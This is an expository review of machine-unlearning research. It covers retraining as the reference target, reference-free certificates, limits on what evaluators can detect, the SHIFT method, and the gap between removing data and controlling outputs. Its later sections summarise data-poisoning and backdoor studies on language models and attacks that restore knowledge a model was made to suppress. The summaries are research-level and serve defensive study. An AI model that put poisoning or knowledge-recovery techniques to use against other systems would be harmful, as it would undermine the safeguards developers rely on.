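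A smaller experiment allows the same check with two targets. Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model three responses to 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded offers to help. They trained it on these responses in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the offers. In four orders, only that offer became less likely. In the remaining two, which both began with that offer, the other offer also became less likely than the refusal.

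Without the unwanted wording, three of the six histories become refusal then offer, and the other three become offer then refusal. In each group, one history lost both offers and the other two lost only one. Histories in the same group have the same retrained model as their target, so the target can't explain this difference. Yu and colleagues call the loss of both offers "deep" forgetting, which is desirable for safety. But the other offer was in the retain set, so a retrained model would have learned it. By that standard, deep forgetting probably removed too much.

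The replay experiments show how much the choice of target can matter. Abdullah X removed the same examples from a 160-million-parameter model in three ways: replacing them with dummies, leaving their places empty, and packing the remaining examples into new batches. The three runs ended with different weights. He also deleted 400 TOFU answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and compared the result with TOFU's usual retrained model, which came from a different training run. The deletion was exact, but the model's forget quality was about 4 × 10⁻⁸, almost the same as before. The mismatch in training may be the reason, but he didn't train a matching reference to check.

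Yu and colleagues didn't train a reference model without the refusals either. Their experiments show that the unlearned models disagree too much to all be right, but they don't show how far each one is from the model it should match.

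## Can unlearning be judged without building the reference?

A developer who had the retrained model could use it and wouldn't need unlearning, so the people who most need to check an unlearned model usually don't have a retrained one to compare it with. Yoon and colleagues still want every claim of unlearning to include an explicit reference, or the strongest reasonable proxy if full retraining isn't feasible. Other researchers have tried to do without a reference. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025), for example, defines a score for how completely a model has unlearned each example, but nobody can observe that score directly, so the method predicts it.

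Researchers have to try a reference-free test in a case where they do have the reference to find out whether it works. Yang and Yeung (2026) did this with small language models in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, and ran the same tests on the reference and the unlearned models.

### Eight invented facts

Yang and Yeung took nine public language models with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters and taught each one eight invented facts. Four of the facts formed the forget set, and the other four formed the retain set along with ordinary Wikipedia text. The original model was trained on both sets, while the reference went through the same extra training without the forget set. Like TOFU's retrained model, this reference shares its pretraining with the original model.

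The retained facts keep the task from being trivial. If the extra training had taught the model only the facts to be forgotten, a developer could get a nearly perfect result by going back to the model from before that training.

Yang and Yeung repeated the experiment with five random seeds for each model and call each of the 45 combinations a cell. In each cell, they used four or five methods at different settings to produce 16 or 20 unlearned models, for a total of 820 across all cells.

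### Familiar wording and new wording

Researchers often compare an unlearned model with the reference on the same phrasings they used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung also asked about the facts in new words. Many models that were close enough to the reference on the familiar phrasings to count as adequate had kept the facts. On the held-out phrasings, their loss on the answers they were meant to forget was on average 2.82 nats lower than the level for facts that no model had learned, a difference that makes an answer about 17 times as probable.

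In the novelist's case, a model like this might no longer complete the sentence "The hero of the book is" but still give the right name when a user asks who the book is about. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues more generally that forgetting on a benchmark's predefined questions is weak evidence that the information can't be retrieved in other ways.

The problem was worst for methods that train on particular phrasings. These were gradient ascent and NPO, each combined with training on the retain set, and KL reversion, which trains the model to answer like the starting model on the forget facts and like the original model on everything else. Between 77% and 87% of the models they produced still held the facts. Models produced by methods that edit the weights more directly also forgot the facts under new phrasings, but these methods damaged the retained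 facts more.

Yang and Yeung also report that, when all the methods had forgotten equally, KL reversion and one of the weight-editing methods ended up about twice as close to the reference as gradient ascent and NPO. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measured closeness on the familiar phrasings, and their other result discredits that comparison. KL reversion is also one of the methods that tended to keep the facts.

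### A certificate that the reference fails

Yang and Yeung next tried to certify unlearned models without using the reference. Their certificate had three conditions:

- The model must not predict the forgotten facts better than facts it never learned.
- Its loss on the retained facts must be at most 0.5 nats.
- It must survive a round trip. The evaluator trains the unlearned model on the forget facts again and compares it with the original model on the retained facts and Wikipedia text. The KL divergence must be at most 0.5 nats.

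The round trip tests for side effects. If unlearning removed only the four facts, teaching them again should produce a model very similar to the original. Any damage to other knowledge should remain.

Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models met all three conditions, but the reference itself met them in only 1 of the 45 cells, so the low count may not mean that nearly all the methods were bad. The reference passed the comparison with never-learned facts in 43 cells, the limit on retained facts in 11 and the round trip in 7.

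The limits were too strict. Even the original model, which had trained on the retained facts, met the limit for them in only 4 cells. Its median loss on them was 1.20 nats, or a probability of about 0.30, while the limit of 0.5 nats requires about 0.61. It also failed its own round trip in 31 cells, because more training on facts it already knew changed its other predictions by more than the limit allowed. With fewer training steps, three of the five model families stayed under the limit.

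A developer could have found this mistake without a reference by running the last two tests on the original model. The reference was more useful for finding out how much variation to allow. Yang and Yeung retrained the reference three times in one cell from each family and compared the losses on individual facts. The difference that 90% of comparisons stayed within ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93. At 0.93 nats, one retrained model gives an answer about 2.5 times the probability that another does.

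*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) does not treat a retrained model as "a gold-standard oracle", partly because the model depends on one training recipe and other valid solutions may exist. But retraining noise doesn't explain the gap of 2.82 nats, because it shifts the results for individual facts up or down, and much of it should cancel in an average over 948 measurements.

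### Comparing with facts the model never learned

The part of the certificate that worked was the comparison with never-learned facts, which Yang and Yeung call a screen. They invented 16 more facts of the same kind and never taught them to any model. For each fact, they computed:

Δ = (unlearned model's loss on the answer) − (starting model's loss on the answer)

Suppose the starting model has a loss of 9.0 on a forgotten fact and 8.0 on a never-learned one, and the unlearned model's losses are 6.5 and 8.3. Then Δ is −2.5 for the forgotten fact and +0.3 for the never-learned one, so the model probably still knows the forgotten fact. Subtracting the starting model's loss corrects for some answers being harder to guess than others. General damage to the unlearned model would raise both values of Δ, so it shouldn't be mistaken for forgetting.

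The screen then ranks all the values of Δ. The four facts should be at the bottom if the model still retains them, but could fall anywhere if it doesn't.

#### Why four never-learned facts are too few

Four forgotten facts and four never-learned ones can be arranged in 70 ways, counting only which places the forgotten facts occupy. The clearest possible sign of remaining knowledge is all four forgotten facts at the bottom, which would happen by chance once in 70 times, or 1.4%. That is below the usual threshold of 5%, but the evaluator is testing up to 20 models in a cell, so that threshold would produce too many false alarms. The correction that Yang and Yeung use lowers it to 0.05/20, or 0.25%. With only four never-learned facts, no result can meet this requirement, so the screen would pass even a model that remembered everything.

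With 16 never-learned facts, there are 4,845 possible arrangements, and the clearest one has a probability of about 0.02%. The general requirement is:

C(m + n, m) ≥ K / α

Here m is the number of forgotten facts, n the number of never-learned facts, K the number of models under test and α the accepted false-alarm rate. C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m of m + n places. Eight never-learned facts would have been just enough, since they give 495 arrangements and the largest cells require 400.

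With four never-learned facts, the exact test excluded none of the 820 models, and with 16 it excluded 498. Adding never-learned facts also takes little compute, because the evaluator only has to run the models on them, whereas a larger forget set would change what the original model learns and therefore the experiment itself.

#### What the screen catches

Yang and Yeung checked the screen on models whose history they knew, using a set of phrasings that they had kept aside and used only once. The screen rejected the original model in all 45 cells and accepted the reference in 44. (The 43 cells in the earlier audit came from a different set of phrasings.)

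A model can pass the screen and still be far from matching the reference. The screen tests only for remaining knowledge, so a model that has forgotten too much passes easily. Among the 322 unlearned models that passed, the median absolute gap between forgotten and never-learned facts was 1.93 nats, and only 28% were reliably within 0.93 nats. A model that suppressed the answers but kept the knowledge could pass all the output-based tests in 12 of the 45 cells.

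Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed limits with limits based on the reference's scores and the retraining noise in each family. This version certified 38 models in 15 cells. Of these models, 29 came from the Qwen family, which had the most retraining noise and therefore the loosest limits. When Yang and Yeung applied the strictest family's tolerance to every model, only 4 remained certified.

In the 15 cells with a certified model, the model the new certificate ranked best was on average 0.80 nats from the reference on held-out phrasings of the forgotten facts, compared with 5.17 nats for the model that looked best on familiar phrasings. The comparison is a little unfair, as Yang and Yeung acknowledge, because the certificate selects for closeness on held-out phrasings. The certificate also can't be computed without a reference, which matters more to a developer who doesn't have one.

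The experiments are also very small. Each cell has only four facts to forget, the largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and the estimates of retraining noise come from three runs per family.

### When the reference's ignorance can be inferred

The screen assumes that a model trained without a fact would predict it no better than any other fact missing from its training data. That is reasonable for invented facts unconnected to the rest of the data. It is less reasonable for the novelist's book, because reviews and interviews left in the data may reveal some of its contents.

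Suppose two companies have each trained a model on the novelist's 200 pages. Only the first company's retain set includes a review that names her main character. Both original models reliably give the name because they were trained on the pages, and all the evaluator's measurements could be the same for both companies. But the first company's retrained model would often give the right name, while the second's would do so only by chance. An evaluator with only those measurements has to make the same choice of unlearned model for both companies, and it will be wrong for at least one of them.

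Yang and Yeung turn this into a theorem. Let τ* be the reference's loss on the forgotten facts, and let X be everything the evaluator measures: the losses of the unlearned models on the forgotten facts, the original model's losses on never-learned facts, and the results of the round trips. A rule that always picks a good unlearned model from X exists if and only if:

τ* = g(X), for some function g

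If the evaluator can work out τ* from X, they can discard every model whose loss is below τ* and choose the one with the smallest round-trip difference from the rest. If they can't, there are two situations with the same X but different values of τ*, as with the two companies, and no rule can be right in both.

The theorem requires two strong assumptions. The round trip must rank the remaining models well enough that the best one is close to the reference, and no model can be good enough in both situations. The theorem also applies only to evaluators restricted to X, because someone who could search the retain set for reviews might learn which situation they were in.

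#### TOFU's guessable facts

TOFU shows what happens when the screen's assumption is false. Yang and Yeung used a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Phi-1.5, with 20 authors to forget.

The retrained model's loss on the forgotten answers was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, because it could predict much of them from the style of the answers it had trained on. On newly written questions that no model had learned, the loss was about 8 nats. An unlearned model that matched the retrained one perfectly would therefore appear to retain knowledge of the authors. The screen excluded all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs.

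Part of this gap may come from the choice of new questions. If a model learns TOFU's style from the retained authors, it should also do better on new authors described in that style, and its loss on those might be well below 8 nats. Better-matched questions could then make the screen work for facts that can be guessed from style, though not for a fact that a particular retained document reveals.

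Yang and Yeung offer a way to detect such cases in advance. The evaluator shows the starting model the retained text that bears on a fact, and measures how well it can then predict the answer:

Ĝ = (starting model's loss with the evidence in its prompt) − (original model's loss)

If the starting model's loss falls to 0.7 nats after it reads the review, and the original model's loss is 0.2, Ĝ is 0.5. A value this low means the fact can almost be inferred from the retained data. If the loss stays at 8.2 nats, Ĝ is 8.0, and the fact is probably safe to use with the screen.

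Yang and Yeung tested Ĝ on 25 cells, varying how much the retained data revealed. Ĝ ranked the cells in almost the same order as the true values computed from the reference, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but its average error of 1.7 nats was larger than typical retraining noise. An evaluator can use Ĝ to identify guessable facts, but it is too rough to replace the reference's score. Using it also requires finding the relevant evidence, which is much harder in a web corpus than in a controlled experiment.

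The theorem doesn't cover tests that use other information. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, propose checking whether a model's outputs on a subset of the data are statistically dependent in a way that indicates the model trained on it. This requires no retrained model, but they designed it for small, random subsets. The novelist's pages share characters and a style, so a model's outputs on them might be dependent even if it never trained on them.

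### Deletions that an evaluator can't see

A test can also fail to detect a real deletion. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 image classifiers on photographs of pets and aircraft, using exact retraining to leave out one photograph at a time. They then tried to detect each deletion from the models' activations.

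Many deletions went undetected when the test used only the directions in the activations that the final layer uses to choose a label. For 7.8% of the photographs, including one of an English cocker spaniel, the deletion became detectable only when the test used more directions. The deletion of a photograph of an American bulldog remained undetected however many directions were used.

The 7.8% figure is not very reliable. Luo and colleagues had only one retrained model for each of these photographs, and they tried ten different numbers of directions while accepting a false alarm rate of up to 5%, so some of the later detections could be chance. An undetected deletion also isn't necessarily the evaluator's mistake, because there may be very little to detect if the photograph hardly affected the original model.

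#### The red circle

Luo and colleagues give a clearer example in which they know the right answer. A model learns to produce every combination of 16 colours and 16 shapes equally often. A model retrained without the red circle should never produce one, and should produce the other 255 combinations equally often.

Suppose the evaluator draws 1,020 samples from the model and counts how often each colour and each shape appears. Deleting the red circle reduces the expected number of red shapes from about 64 to 60, which is well within random variation. Counting each combination separately works much better, because the expected number of red circles falls from about 4 to 0. A combination still in the training data would be missing from the sample by chance only 1.8% of the time.

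Luo and colleagues count a deletion as covered if the evaluator detects it at least 90% of the time and raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for each of the other deletions. Counting colours and shapes separately covered none of the 256 possible deletions, while counting their combinations in the same samples covered all of them.

They also prove a lower limit on how many features an evaluator needs. Suppose each deletion has its own score, a weighted sum of d shared features, and no other deletion may produce more than a fraction ρ of the response that the right one does. For n possible deletions:

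d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

With 256 deletions and ρ = 0.1, the evaluator needs at least 73 features. The separate counts provide only 30 independent features, so no weighting of them could be that selective. This limit doesn't apply to scores that combine the features in more complicated ways than weighting them.

Requests to delete several examples are even harder. A score for deleting examples 1 and 2 may react strongly when only example 1 is gone. In a version with 16 combinations, Luo and colleagues tested all 120 possible pairs, and a pair passed if other deletions produced at most 25% of the right response. Every pair passed when they compared it only with deletions of two unrelated examples, but none passed when they also included deletions of just one example from the pair. Similarly, an evaluator who compares the removal of the novelist's 200 pages only with the removal of other people's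 pages may not notice that a few of hers remain.

#### Coverage of the unlearning methods

Luo and colleagues also tested unlearning methods on the combinations. The best method covered 98% of the deletions with 16 combinations, 29% with 64 and 17% with 256. The conclusion in their abstract that only retraining covers every deletion holds only for their default settings, which mostly limit unlearning to 80 updates. With 800 updates, five of the 28 configurations they tried covered all 256 deletions. Retraining also takes 800 updates, so those configurations saved no training steps.

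The results depend heavily on the evaluator's rule as well. Gradient ascent with training on the retain set covered 17% of the 256 deletions under the main rule, which compares each combination's frequency with a threshold. It covered 99.6% in another test, which used 1,530 samples and flagged a combination only if it never appeared. In that test, the model's distribution over the remaining combinations was still off by about 2.1%, compared with 0.03% for retraining. A high coverage score therefore doesn't establish that a model is close to the reference.

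### Aiming at an estimate of the reference

Georgiev and colleagues traced many failures of unlearning to missing targets, meaning that the developer doesn't know what loss a retrained model would have on each example. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, try to estimate the target from models the developer already has. Their method, SHIFT, applies to knowledge from fine-tuning and needs the weights from before it.

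For example, a model could have two weights and predict the sum of two inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. Both weights are 0 before fine-tuning. The example to retain has inputs (1, 1) and target 4, and the example to forget has inputs (1, 0) and target 4. The original model fits both with weights (4, 0). A model trained only on the retained example would end at (2, 2).

1. **Shrink:** move the original weights halfway back to (0, 0), which gives (2, 0).
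2. **Heal:** train on the retained example. Its prediction is 2 too low, so both weights rise by 1, to (3, 1).
3. **Extrapolate:** these two steps changed the weights by (−1, +1) in total. Double the change and apply it to the original weights, which gives (2, 2).

The result is exactly the retrained model. Shrinking removes half of everything that fine-tuning added, and healing restores whatever the retained data can. The remaining change is half of what only the forget example contributed. Luong and Chen prove that this works for any linearised model if the healing runs to completion.

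Large language models aren't linear, so SHIFT doesn't keep the extrapolated weights. It uses the shrunk and healed model to estimate the retrained model's predictions on the forget set, and trains the original model towards them while keeping its predictions on the retain set unchanged. It repeats this from the new model, for four rounds in total.

Luong and Chen checked the estimate on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 20 TOFU authors to forget. The estimate captured about 80% of the true difference between the original and retrained models on the forgotten answers. But it also changed predictions by nearly 1 nat per token for authors neither model had seen, so SHIFT uses it only on the forget set.

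#### How close it gets

On TOFU, with three Llama models and three sizes of forget set, SHIFT came closer to the retrained model than any of the 11 other methods. Averaged over four measures of the information the model retained about the forgotten authors, its distance was 0.019, compared with 0.071 for NPO, the next best. SHIFT did less well on TOFU's own test, where the average base-10 logarithm of its forget quality was −2.07. That is equivalent to a p-value of about 0.009, so the test could still typically distinguish SHIFT's models from retrained ones.

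The results on MUSE's news articles were more mixed. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Model | Copied wording, forget set | Questions on the forget set | Questions on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
| Retrained | 20.2 | 32.8 | 56.0 |
| NPO | 44.1 | 62.7 | 49.6 |
| SHIFT | 23.5 | 57.2 | 53.9 |

SHIFT closed about 91% of the gap to the retrained model on copied wording, but only 23% on questions about the same articles. As in Yang and Yeung's experiment, the model lost the familiar wording but kept most of the facts.

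SHIFT also did well in a small relearning test. Luong and Chen trained the unlearned models on five of ten forgotten authors and tested them on the other five. SHIFT's model was then 0.008 from a retrained model given the same training, compared with 0.019 for NPO. The main version of this test used only one pass over about 100 questions, so it is weak evidence about resistance to the much longer attacks on filtered models.

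The comparison with other methods calls for caution. Luong and Chen ran each method once per setting in their main results. They chose SHIFT's training budget on one of the nine TOFU settings but left the other methods at their defaults. At the default learning rate, most of those methods stopped well short of the retrained model.

The healing step's contribution is also unclear. When Luong and Chen left it out on one TOFU task, the distance to the retrained model was 0.015, slightly better than the 0.016 with it. At twice the learning rate, healing reduced the distance from 0.011 to 0.006. TOFU may be an easy case, because moving back towards the model from before fine-tuning achieves much of what is needed.

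In principle, the same estimate could serve as a test. Shrinking and healing should not change the retrained model's predictions on the forget set, so an evaluator could apply both steps to any unlearned model and see whether its predictions there changed. Luong and Chen don't try this, and it couldn't fairly judge SHIFT itself, since a model trained to match the estimate would tend to pass even if the estimate was wrong. The test also wouldn't help if the novelist's pages were part of pretraining and there was no useful earlier checkpoint to shrink towards.

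## Is matching the reference the right test of success?

The methods in the last section are meant to bring a model close to the retrained model, or are used to judge how close it has come. But some people who want a model to forget something would be unhappy even with the retrained model. The novelist may find that it still describes her plot, and a safety team that it still answers questions about dangerous pathogens. Whether either result counts as a success depends on what the request was meant to achieve.

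### The case for a fixed target

Yoon and colleagues want to keep the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim for retrain equivalence on a listed forget set. They argue mainly that this target doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the model should say. Once a developer has fixed the list, the training procedure and the measure of distance, two research groups should agree on whether a method succeeded.

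Most other unlearning requests have no such target. If a developer wants a model to stop helping people make bombs, someone has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his novels or the films based on them. Even if a model only has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Each choice of scope leads to a different test, and Yoon and colleagues regard that choice as a matter of policy.

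They consider these goals worthwhile but would rename the methods. They would call gradient ascent and NPO "suppression", because these methods make chosen outputs less likely, and RMU "obfuscation", because it scrambles the model's activations on the target topic. They would class training a model to refuse as a form of alignment. They object to papers that promise deletion but report only that the model no longer gives the original answers. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if researchers added qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", and matched each to its own guarantee and evidence.

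The retraining target still involves some policy, because someone has to list the data to remove. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer who removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman still has to decide about photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. If a woman asks a company to remove all pictures of her, the company has to decide about family photographs and pictures in which she is in the background. The definition of unlearning gives a clear answer only after someone has settled these cases. That is still an advantage, since other people can inspect the list and repeat the test.

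### A skill learned from forbidden data

The retraining standard is most persuasive when a model has learned a general skill from the forget set. Yoon and colleagues call such a skill a **derived capability** if it plausibly comes from training on the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it. Their main example is the developer who trained a model on mathematical solutions without permission. The solutions are step-by-step reasoning traces from another company's model. Several companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so the developer may later have to remove the traces.

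With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Model | Problems in the traces | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 70% |
| Retrained without the traces | 50% | 45% |
| Trained to refuse the problems in the traces | 0% | 70% |
| After too much gradient ascent | 5% | 15% |

The refusing model fails the retraining standard because it keeps the full 25-point gain on new problems that the developer got from the forbidden data. A benchmark that checks only the problems in the traces would still rank it first. The model in the last row also fails the standard, because it has lost skill that the developer's other data would have given it.

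Yoon and colleagues admit that this result is often uncomfortable, since the developer has to make a useful model worse. They argue that it follows from the purpose of deletion, and that a method designed to save the skill serves a different purpose. They want benchmarks to include new problems that require the skill but don't reuse anything from the forget set. A high score on these problems counts against the unlearned model if the retrained model scores low. They also want evaluators to check whether harmless further training restores the skill in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one.

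One objection is that the retrained model may not be the model the developer would have built. Without the forbidden traces, the developer might have licensed other solutions or paid mathematicians to write some. The definition changes only the listed data and doesn't account for such replacements, which makes the target clear but possibly harsh. However, the developer can still buy licensed solutions afterward and train the unlearned model on them. This makes the check on further training especially important, because if the old skill was only suppressed, a few licensed solutions might bring all of it back, and the developer would still be profiting from the forbidden traces.

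### When the complaint is about outputs

Many people care more about what a model produces than about what data it was trained on. Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data and controlling outputs are different goals, and that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

Their best example is CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so in this respect it is already a reference model. But the data included people's own photographs, some taken at places like Disney World. When a user asks for Mickey Mouse, the model can still produce a picture that a court might find too similar to Disney's character.

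A model can also reveal something about a person without having trained on that person's data. Bogen and colleagues imagine a company that retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of many similar people. When a user gives the model the person's address and other public details, it correctly infers a health condition. This harms the person's privacy even though the deletion was perfect.

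Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model can still give the answer, but argue that it should if the answer also appears in data the company may lawfully use. Someone who wants the model not to give the answer even then is asking for a rule about outputs, which needs a separate test.

Yoon and colleagues give a similar reply to the objection that a retrained model may invent answers. A model that never saw the novelist's pages might confidently make up an ending for her book, which she could dislike more than an accurate summary. They regard this as an expected result of removing information, since unlearning was never meant to guarantee truthful answers. The reply is consistent, but it doesn't help the novelist. Bogen and colleagues note that even a false inference about someone's health can violate that person's privacy.

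A company can unlearn the pages, compare the result with a retrained model, and only then train the model to decline questions about the book. If it adds the refusals before the comparison, the model will look very different from the reference even if the removal worked perfectly.

#### What the law may require

The two goals also correspond to different legal demands. Machine-learning researchers often assume that the right to erasure in European privacy law covers trained models as well as stored data, but Bogen and colleagues write that this is still under debate. In a 2019 case, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different remedy, under which Google had to hide certain links when someone in the EU searched for a person's name but didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying information.

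If a person objects only because a company used her data without consent, removing the data may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about her from data other people agreed to share. But if she objects to what the model tells strangers, the company has to control the outputs. California regulators treat inferred information as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile of someone.

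In US copyright law, a work infringes if its expression is "substantially similar" to that of a protected work, and courts have no simple formula for similarity. A parody of Spiderman may be lawful when a very similar picture isn't. The difference depends partly on how someone uses the picture, so neither a retrained model nor an output filter can reliably separate lawful pictures from unlawful ones.

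Removal and output control can also conflict. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, so it probably needs training on pictures of him. A company that wants to block passages from the novelist's book may need to keep a copy of the pages she asked it to delete.

A company sued for copyright infringement might offer a retrained model as evidence. It could argue that a model trained without the plaintiff's work still produces similar pictures, so the work didn't cause the similarity. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the training data, and because retraining noise affects the outputs. Training with several seeds would reduce the problem of noise, but it wouldn't address any remaining copies or adaptations.

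Given these difficulties, they advise judges and regulators to expect reasonable best efforts. A regulator might require a company to remove the listed data and suppress related outputs, but not impose a massive fine if something similar still gets through. They also suggest that people often really want output control, so researchers who hope to influence policy might do better to work on that. Yoon and colleagues wouldn't object to this work, as long as nobody presented it as proof of deletion.

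### Low capability under attack

People who worry about misuse object for a different reason. If a model can help someone make a weapon, they hardly care whether the model learned how from a document listed for removal, pieced the answer together from harmless ones or guessed. They want the model to be bad at the task even when someone tries hard to get help.

Let A be a set of attacks, and let s(Θ, a) be the score of model Θ on dangerous questions under attack a. The safety test and the retraining test are then:

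Safety: max over a in A of s(Θ′, a) ≤ c

Retraining: |s(Θ′, a) − s(Θ_R, a)| ≤ τ, for every a in A

Here c is the highest score the developer considers safe, and τ is the tolerance for differences from the retrained model. Suppose c is 30%, τ is two percentage points and the retrained model scores 45% under the strongest attack. An unlearned model that scores 46% under that attack can pass the retraining test but fails the safety test. One that scores 26% passes the safety test but fails the retraining test, because it has lost more than retraining would remove.

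*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends WMDP into a benchmark along these lines. It reports the highest score that any of several attacks achieves and the model's score on new, safe questions closely related to the dangerous ones. On one of the two language models tested, two unlearning methods reduced the score on direct questions to about the level of guessing. Under attack, one of the unlearned models stayed close to that level, while the other regained most of the original model's accuracy. Both had also lost most of their ability to answer the safe questions.

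A reference model would make these results easier to interpret. Some of the attacks put related text or solved questions in the prompt, which even a model that never learned the subject could use. By comparing against a filtered model, an evaluator could estimate how much of the recovered accuracy came from the prompt and how much from leftover knowledge. The filtered model would also show whether losing the safe knowledge was unavoidable. Diamant and colleagues write that no method should be able to recover what a model has truly unlearned. A retrained model might fail that test too, though it is a reasonable demand for safety.

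Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, come to a nearly opposite conclusion about the role of retraining. Their survey lists the minimum a defence must achieve against each kind of threat. They think suppression is enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but that for hazardous knowledge and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in the training data), the model must be equivalent to a retrained one. They worry that an attacker who has the weights can undo suppression.

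This is a good reason to avoid leaving knowledge in the weights, but it doesn't show that the retrained model is safe. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course. Removing specialist papers wouldn't change that, and removing high-school chemistry would make the model much less useful. A developer may also do better than the reference, since DETER took much longer to retrain than a document-filtered model. So for hazardous knowledge, the reference is useful for diagnosis but is a poor definition of success.

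Bogen and colleagues also doubt both tests because whether a person can make something dangerous depends on what that person already knows. A model might supply one harmless-looking detail about a chemical reaction that completes a plan the user got elsewhere. Neither a low score on dangerous questions nor a perfect match with a reference model can rule this out.

### When silence would be enough

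The retraining standard is sometimes stricter than necessary. Suppose the novelist only wants a company's chatbot to stop quoting her book. The company runs the chatbot on its own servers, so users can't change the weights, and a filter blocks any answer that shares a long passage with the book. If the filter works, she has what she asked for, and retraining a model to check whether the book still influences the weights would waste money.

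Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is often a sufficient goal, but they argue that the evidence for it is usually weaker than it looks, because an evaluator tries a fixed set of questions and users will try others. The company also has to be careful about how the model withholds the information, since refusing to discuss a single author can reveal who complained.

The filter also stops helping if the company publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, or train it further until it produces the quotations again. Non-disclosure then depends on what remains in the weights, so comparing the model with a retrained one becomes much more useful. The right test for the same request can therefore depend on how the company releases the model.

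Cost is the other common reason for abandoning the reference. Yoon and colleagues reply that the expense of checking a goal doesn't change the goal, and that a developer with neither a retrained model nor a proxy can claim only non-disclosure. This seems right as a rule for describing results, but it does little to help a company that is legally required to delete data and can't afford to prove that it has.

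### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of the training examples to make the model misbehave. This is a useful test case because the harm is visible, and retraining without the poisoned examples removes it. If a developer knows every poisoned example, making the model match the retrained one also stops the harm.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, first published the results of such a test in 2024. They poisoned an image classifier and GPT-2, which they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, usually by altering 1.5% of the training examples. They then gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. The attacks were of three main types:

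- **Indiscriminate** poison lowers the model's accuracy on everything.
- **Targeted** poison makes the model misjudge particular inputs, such as reviews that contain the word "Disney".
- **Gaussian** poison adds faint random noise to the training examples. It barely affects accuracy but leaves a trace in the model.

No method matched retraining against all the attacks. The simplest one, further training on the retain set, did well against indiscriminate poison. With 1,250 poisoned images, it raised the classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But it usually failed against targeted and Gaussian poison. Gradient ascent helped against those two in the image classifier but not in GPT-2, and it reduced the indiscriminately poisoned classifier to guessing. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against indiscriminate poison, but in their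 own results it raised the same classifier's accuracy to 84.2%.

The Gaussian poison works like a hidden signature. The evaluator keeps a record of the noise added to each example and later measures:

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε · ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the noise added to one example, and ε is the standard deviation of that noise. The gradient g shows how the model's loss on the clean version of the example would change if each input value changed slightly. ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the sum of the products of the matching entries of g and ξ, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the model doesn't depend on the noise, I follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a poisoned model, the mean is higher.

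An evaluator who flags every example with I above 2.33 will flag 1% of examples by chance if the model doesn't depend on the noise, and about 2.1% if the mean has risen to 0.3. The difference is small for any single example but becomes clear over hundreds, and the evaluator needs to train only one model. A standard membership inference attack found little wrong with most of the unlearned models, while the noise test found remaining influence in all of them.

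How much this failure matters depends on the goal. Gaussian poison does almost no harm, so a developer who only wants the classifier to work could ignore what remains of it. Under the retraining standard, the remaining poison counts as a failure because data that should have been removed still affect the model. The failures on targeted poison matter for both goals.

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran simpler experiments with linear models to explain the failures. Removing poison required a larger change to the weights than removing the same share of random clean examples. Much of that change was in directions that further training on clean data hardly affected. This would explain why further training on the retain set often leaves the poison in place.

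These results are more than two years old, the models were small, and later work has had more success against some attacks. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a way to train a poisoned language model to output its own trigger, which the developer can use to unlearn the backdoor. It reports that, after unlearning, the trigger worked at most 5.1% of the time on each of the five poisoned models. When the triggers came from a weaker version of the method, the rates stayed between 39% and 100%, so success depended heavily on finding the right trigger.

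This doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because the attacks were different and a low success rate for the trigger doesn't show that the model matches one trained without the poison. But a developer who wants to remove a backdoor probably only needs the trigger to stop working and the model to stay useful.

### When the developer has found only part of the poison

In the cases so far, the developer has known every poisoned example. In practice, a developer who checks a sample of a huge web corpus will find only some of them. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation, where the retraining standard fails most clearly.

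Let M be the set of all the poisoned examples and F the ones the developer has found. The share found is:

α = |F| / |M|

The usual reference is a model retrained on D without F. When α is below 1, F contains only part of M, so the reference model is still trained on the rest. An unlearning method that matched this reference perfectly would also reproduce whatever harm the undiscovered examples cause. The right reference is a model trained on D without any of M. Researchers who planted the poison themselves can train that model, but a developer who doesn't know what else is in M can't.

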